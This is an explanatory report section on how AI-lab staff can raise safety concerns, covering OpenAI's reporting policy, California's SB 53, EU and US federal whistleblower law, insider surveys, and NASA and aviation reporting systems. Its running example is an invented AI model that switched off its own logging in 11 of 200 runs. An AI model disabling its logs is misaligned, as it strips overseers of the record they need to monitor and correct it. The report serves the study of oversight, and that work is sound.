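An anonymous form lowers q, the chance of a label in the earlier inequality p × b > q × L + r × M, because colleagues can't call an engineer a doomer for a report they don't know she made. Requiring an answer to every report raises p, the chance that a report changes anything. Letting her report to someone other than her manager helps if he would mock her or leave out the numbers. A lab can also make dissent someone's job, for example by appointing an engineer to argue against each launch. Her objections would reveal little about her own opinions, so colleagues would be less likely to label her, but they might take her less seriously for the same reason.

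In the invented lab where mockery was common, the engineer stayed quiet because she expected a benefit of 1.4 and harm of 2.0. Suppose an anonymous form cuts her chance of being labelled from 0.10 to 0.02 and her chance of losing her job from 0.03 to 0.01. Her expected harm falls to 0.02 × 8 + 0.01 × 40 = 0.56, which is less than the benefit, so she speaks up.

A ban on retaliation lowers r, the chance that she loses her job, but may not change q. Firing or demoting someone would break such a ban, but smirking at them is hard to prohibit. The post *Call on AI Companies*, from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), warns that a company may quietly move the person who complained to another team. One lab insider told AIWI that using official channels would probably bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination".

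### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI published its *Raising Concerns Policy* in October 2024, after the row over its non-disparagement agreements. That version let staff raise concerns anonymously through an "Integrity Line". The January 2026 revision keeps the line and forbids retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith.

The policy covers interns and contractors as well as employees. They can report any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could cause harm, even if nobody has broken a law. An engineer needs only to reasonably believe that the matter deserves more attention, so she could report 11 bad runs out of 200 without waiting two weeks to be sure.

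OpenAI's definition of retaliation includes harassment and "a pattern of intentionally isolating you or singling you out for negative treatment". That covers some of the exclusion office workers feared in the 2003 interviews. But an employee would have to show that her colleagues were isolating her on purpose because of her report. A single joke would probably not count, nor would a colleague who stopped asking for her opinion. The definition also exempts "honest feedback", which is how a manager might describe calling her alarmist.

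OpenAI handles hazard reports less formally than complaints about misconduct, such as fraud or harassment.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| First reply | Within two business days, as a target | No deadline given |
| Later news | An update within 30 days in most cases | A message when the review ends |
| Who looks into it | Usually an investigation team | The Compliance team, with technical experts |
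| What they try to find out | Whether someone broke a law or policy | Whether the right people are deciding with enough information |
| Check for retaliation afterwards | Possible after 30 to 45 days, for some complaints | None mentioned |

OpenAI says that a safety review is not a formal investigation. The review's aim is still sensible, because it is close to what this report means by escalation. In the invented case of the model that switched off its log, a reviewer would ask whether the executive knew about the 11 runs and find that he had seen only "some odd logging behaviour". Compliance could then take the matter to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the board's safety committee.

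OpenAI encourages staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary meetings first, because people there understand the technical background. That is reasonable, but staff who fear being labelled are most exposed in those meetings. OpenAI's policy also requires managers to pass issues on promptly, which may help a nervous team lead. She can tell an executive that she had to forward the finding, and so avoid appearing to endorse it.

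AIWI argues that the protections in OpenAI's policy may be voluntary rather than legally binding, and that the channel is not clearly separate from the company's lawyers, personnel staff and executives. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* made a similar point about the 2024 version, under which reports went through the legal team that would have to defend the company. Since the revision, Compliance has run the anonymous line, but it is still a department of OpenAI.

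Staff may also report to regulators or Congress without telling OpenAI. The policy doesn't list outside safety evaluators among the authorities they can approach, and OpenAI (2026) still forbids staff to reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures.

That gap may matter to the three researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) gives their side, though Koch founded AIWI and is not neutral. Tomek Korbak had been a contact for one of the outside groups investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni says he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. The three deny going beyond their jobs, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. Colleagues who read either account could conclude that talking to evaluators is risky.

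### Other labs' policies

Other labs have published less. In answers collected for Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI linked to its public policy, while Anthropic and xAI said theirs were not public. Anthropic did disclose three main channels for staff to raise safety concerns, though, with protections for confidentiality and for reporting to outside bodies, according to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025).

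Transformer reported in late 2025 that Anthropic was about to publish its full policy. In January 2026, AIWI still described OpenAI as the only major lab to have published one, but noted that Anthropic had committed to doing so. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, did not answer Transformer's questions about publishing theirs. Koch said an AI company, which he would not name, had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for labs to publish their policies.

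The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored the whistleblowing policies of eight companies. For provisions specific to AI safety, three companies scored between 7 and 9, and the other five scored zero. One of those three scored zero for protecting people who report, for example, that their company deliberately deceived outside evaluators. A company that discloses nothing may score zero even if its internal rules are good.

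### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is the first US state law with whistleblower protections specific to AI companies. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Some duties apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

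The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. An employee can use it if she believes in good faith that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) adds that the company must update her every month and give its officers and directors a summary of reports and responses every quarter. It must also remind staff of their rights in writing every year.

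The quarterly summary deals with the relay step, since a middle manager can no longer keep a report from the board forever. But whoever writes the summary can soften it, just as the team lead softened her weekly update. The summary may also come too late, because a report made at a random point in the quarter would wait about six weeks on average, and the engineer in the example had nine days. Quarterly summaries are the legal minimum, so a lab could tell its directors about a report the same afternoon.

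The law also covers few people. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that a "covered employee" is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These people are paid to look for hazards, so colleagues are less likely to think them odd for reporting one. An engineer who finds a fault while building a product can't say that looking for hazards is her job, and the law may not cover her. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

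The danger must also meet a threshold, which *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts at more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. An engineer who isn't sure that 11 unusual runs mean anything would have to connect them to a disaster on that scale, which is the kind of claim that gets people called doomers.

An employee may have an easier route if the lab has broken its own safety framework. Before SB 53 became law, *Call on AI Companies* warned that staff who reported such a breach might have no legal protection. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so breaking a framework can now violate the act. If the lab has promised in its framework to keep logs of what its models do, a covered employee could report that logs are missing without having to predict a catastrophe.

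An older law protects other California employees who report a violation of any law or regulation, either inside the company or to a government agency, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025). It doesn't cover reports of a danger that breaks no law or regulation.

### Europe and the US Congress

The EU's Whistleblowing Directive of 2019 protects a much wider group, which includes former employees, job applicants, contractors and shareholders, according to OpenAI's appendix for Europe. They can report to their employer or to the authorities, but the directive protects disclosures to the press only in limited circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public.

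The directive covers breaches of EU law. Koch said these would include breaches of the EU AI Act from August 2026, in a 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution titled *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*. According to Transformer, the EU had launched a secure tool for reporting AI concerns by the end of 2025. Koch's group says it has good reason to think that several AI companies' internal policies violate the directive, but it offered the details only in private.

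US federal law has no equivalent. Senator Charles Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect AI workers who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues point out that this standard has applied to government employees for decades and does not require a catastrophe. The bill would also stop companies from forcing whistleblower disputes into private arbitration.

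In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Their version also covers contractors. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Koch, might have wanted that protection in 2022, when he was an outside tester of OpenAI's GPT-4. He says OpenAI dropped him from the programme after he took his concerns about its safety testing to the board.

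Congress had not settled the matter by mid-September. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations listed whistleblower protections among the measures deserving Congress's attention, but did not include them in their minimum requirements (ARI, 2026).

Even the strongest of these proposals addresses only retaliation. An engineer who won her case could recover lost pay, but a court would not order her colleagues to take her seriously.

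### What lab staff know and expect

A reporting channel can't help people who don't know it exists. In the interview, Koch gave early results from AIWI's 2025 survey of insiders at frontier labs. He said 55% of respondents were unaware of a whistleblowing policy that their company claimed to have, and most had received no training on it. About half had little confidence in their ability to judge whether something was a serious risk. Over 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers, and none was confident that the government would understand or act on a report.

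Koch did not say how many people answered the survey. If there were 20, the 55% would be 11 people, and the true share could plausibly be between about a third and three-quarters. AIWI also found respondents partly through its own network, which may have attracted people who already distrusted their employers. The survey predates SB 53's yearly reminders, so more staff may know about their reporting channels now.

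Some of the answers concern the fear of getting a reputation. One person told AIWI that it felt "uncomfortable to inquire" about the company's procedures. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page, cites a former insider who said that managers automatically learned which employees had taken whistleblowing training. If so, an employee could attract suspicion before she had anything to report. Another respondent found it hard to tell appropriate concerns from inappropriate ones, and worried about turning minor issues into major crises. A lab could ease that worry by publishing examples of past reports, including some that turned out to be nothing.

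*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency poll in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet in a meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. Their reasons included fear of an industry blacklist (42%) and fear of losing equity (40%). The 82% is close to the 85% in the 2003 interviews, but the poll is weak evidence about frontier labs because "AI workers" could include almost anyone in the industry. It also groups safety concerns with accuracy concerns, so some respondents may have kept quiet about an exaggerated sales claim.

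AIWI has since designed a better survey with Coventry University, open to staff at six labs. It covers barriers to speaking up and includes trivial questions that only insiders could answer, to catch impostors. There appear to be no published results yet. A question about fear of being called a doomer would be easy to add.

### NASA after Columbia

NASA gave its engineers more ways to object after it lost Columbia. In his 2011 slides, Rocha listed an ombuds office, a safety reporting system, an independent engineering centre and anonymous forms at flight management team meetings. Some programmes let a dissenter appeal up to the head of NASA. The director of engineering at Rocha's space centre, or a stand-in, also joined the flight management team and received a full briefing on issues and concerns before each meeting.

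NASA had set up the safety reporting system after the Challenger disaster, and the posters that Rocha quoted in his unsent email came from it. So he knew about the channel but tried to work through his managers. A confidential report that took weeks to process would have been useless during a 16-day flight anyway.

By 2011, eight years after the accident, Rocha thought managers were already becoming less receptive to dissent. They had been eager to listen to everything at first, but he wrote that this "wanes as time passes" and that dissenting opinions were "not as strongly invited". He also warned that emotions could still colour technical discussions. The formal channels still existed, so a lab that checked only whether it had a policy would miss this kind of decline.

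He gave no figures on how often engineers used the new routes, and there seems to be no public count of dissent at NASA before and after Columbia. His slides record one engineer's impression, though he had more reason than most to notice the change.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

Aviation has an older and much busier system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976 for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics send NASA accounts of mistakes and near misses. NASA's analysts can contact them for details, then remove their names before sharing the findings.

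NASA doesn't employ or license the people who report to it, so it has no reason to punish them. The FAA also generally waives penalties for a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation, though not for accidents or crimes. Pilots therefore have a selfish reason to file reports. No AI lab or government seems to offer similar protection to an engineer who admits that she misconfigured a test.

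Aviation workers file far more reports now than in the 1970s, but there are also more flights, and filing online is easier than posting a form, so the growth doesn't show how much confidentiality contributed. The reporting system was also built to overcome fear of punishment, and a pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude probably worries more about losing her licence than about being labelled.

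Evidence from ordinary companies has a similar gap. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study, which analysed nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 US public companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. The reports may not be the cause, because managers who listen well may both attract reports and avoid trouble. The companies also already had channels, so the study can't show whether opening one makes people speak up. It does suggest that a lab shouldn't be embarrassed by a high number of reports.

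No major AI lab publishes counts of whistleblowing reports, according to AIWI, whereas 54% of 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study published statistics on whistleblowing.

### Small teams and uncertain findings

Anonymity offers little protection when few people could have known about a problem. Suppose four people saw the results of the rewritten tasks, and one of them has a reputation as a doomer. If their manager assumes she is six times as likely as each of the others to have written an anonymous report, he would put the chance that she wrote it at 6/9, or about 67%. If one of the other three wrote it, that person may escape blame, but she gets blamed for a report she didn't make. Colleagues who like her might hesitate to file anything.

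An anonymous report also hides the reporter's track record. In the earlier example with expensive checks, the manager would act on a report signed by the rarely worried colleague, but ignore an anonymous one because it could have come from the worrier. The colleague could partly fix this by attaching the logs, because anyone could then rerun the tasks without knowing who found the fault. OpenAI's line also lets reviewers ask an anonymous reporter questions.

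Signing a report has its own risks. AIWI cites research in which people who had reported internally made up more than 90% of retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most people try internal channels first, so this share doesn't show that those channels are riskier. If 95% of the people who reported went to their employer, a 90% share of the retaliation cases would mean that internal reporting was slightly safer than average.

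Reporting channels designed for breaches of law are poorly suited to the findings that a label is most likely to suppress. An engineer who can name a broken rule doesn't need to persuade anyone that AI is dangerous, but one with only 11 strange runs and a bad feeling may not qualify for protection under SB 53 or the older California law. OpenAI's policy would accept her report, but reviewers could reasonably conclude that the right people had already considered the risk.

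She might first want to know whether her worry is silly. AIWI runs a service called Third Opinion that lets lab staff anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information or naming their employer. An expert could tell her that the pattern is a common bug, and nobody at work would hear that she had been alarmed. But whether the pattern in 11 out of 200 runs is a bug or a warning may depend on details she isn't allowed to share.
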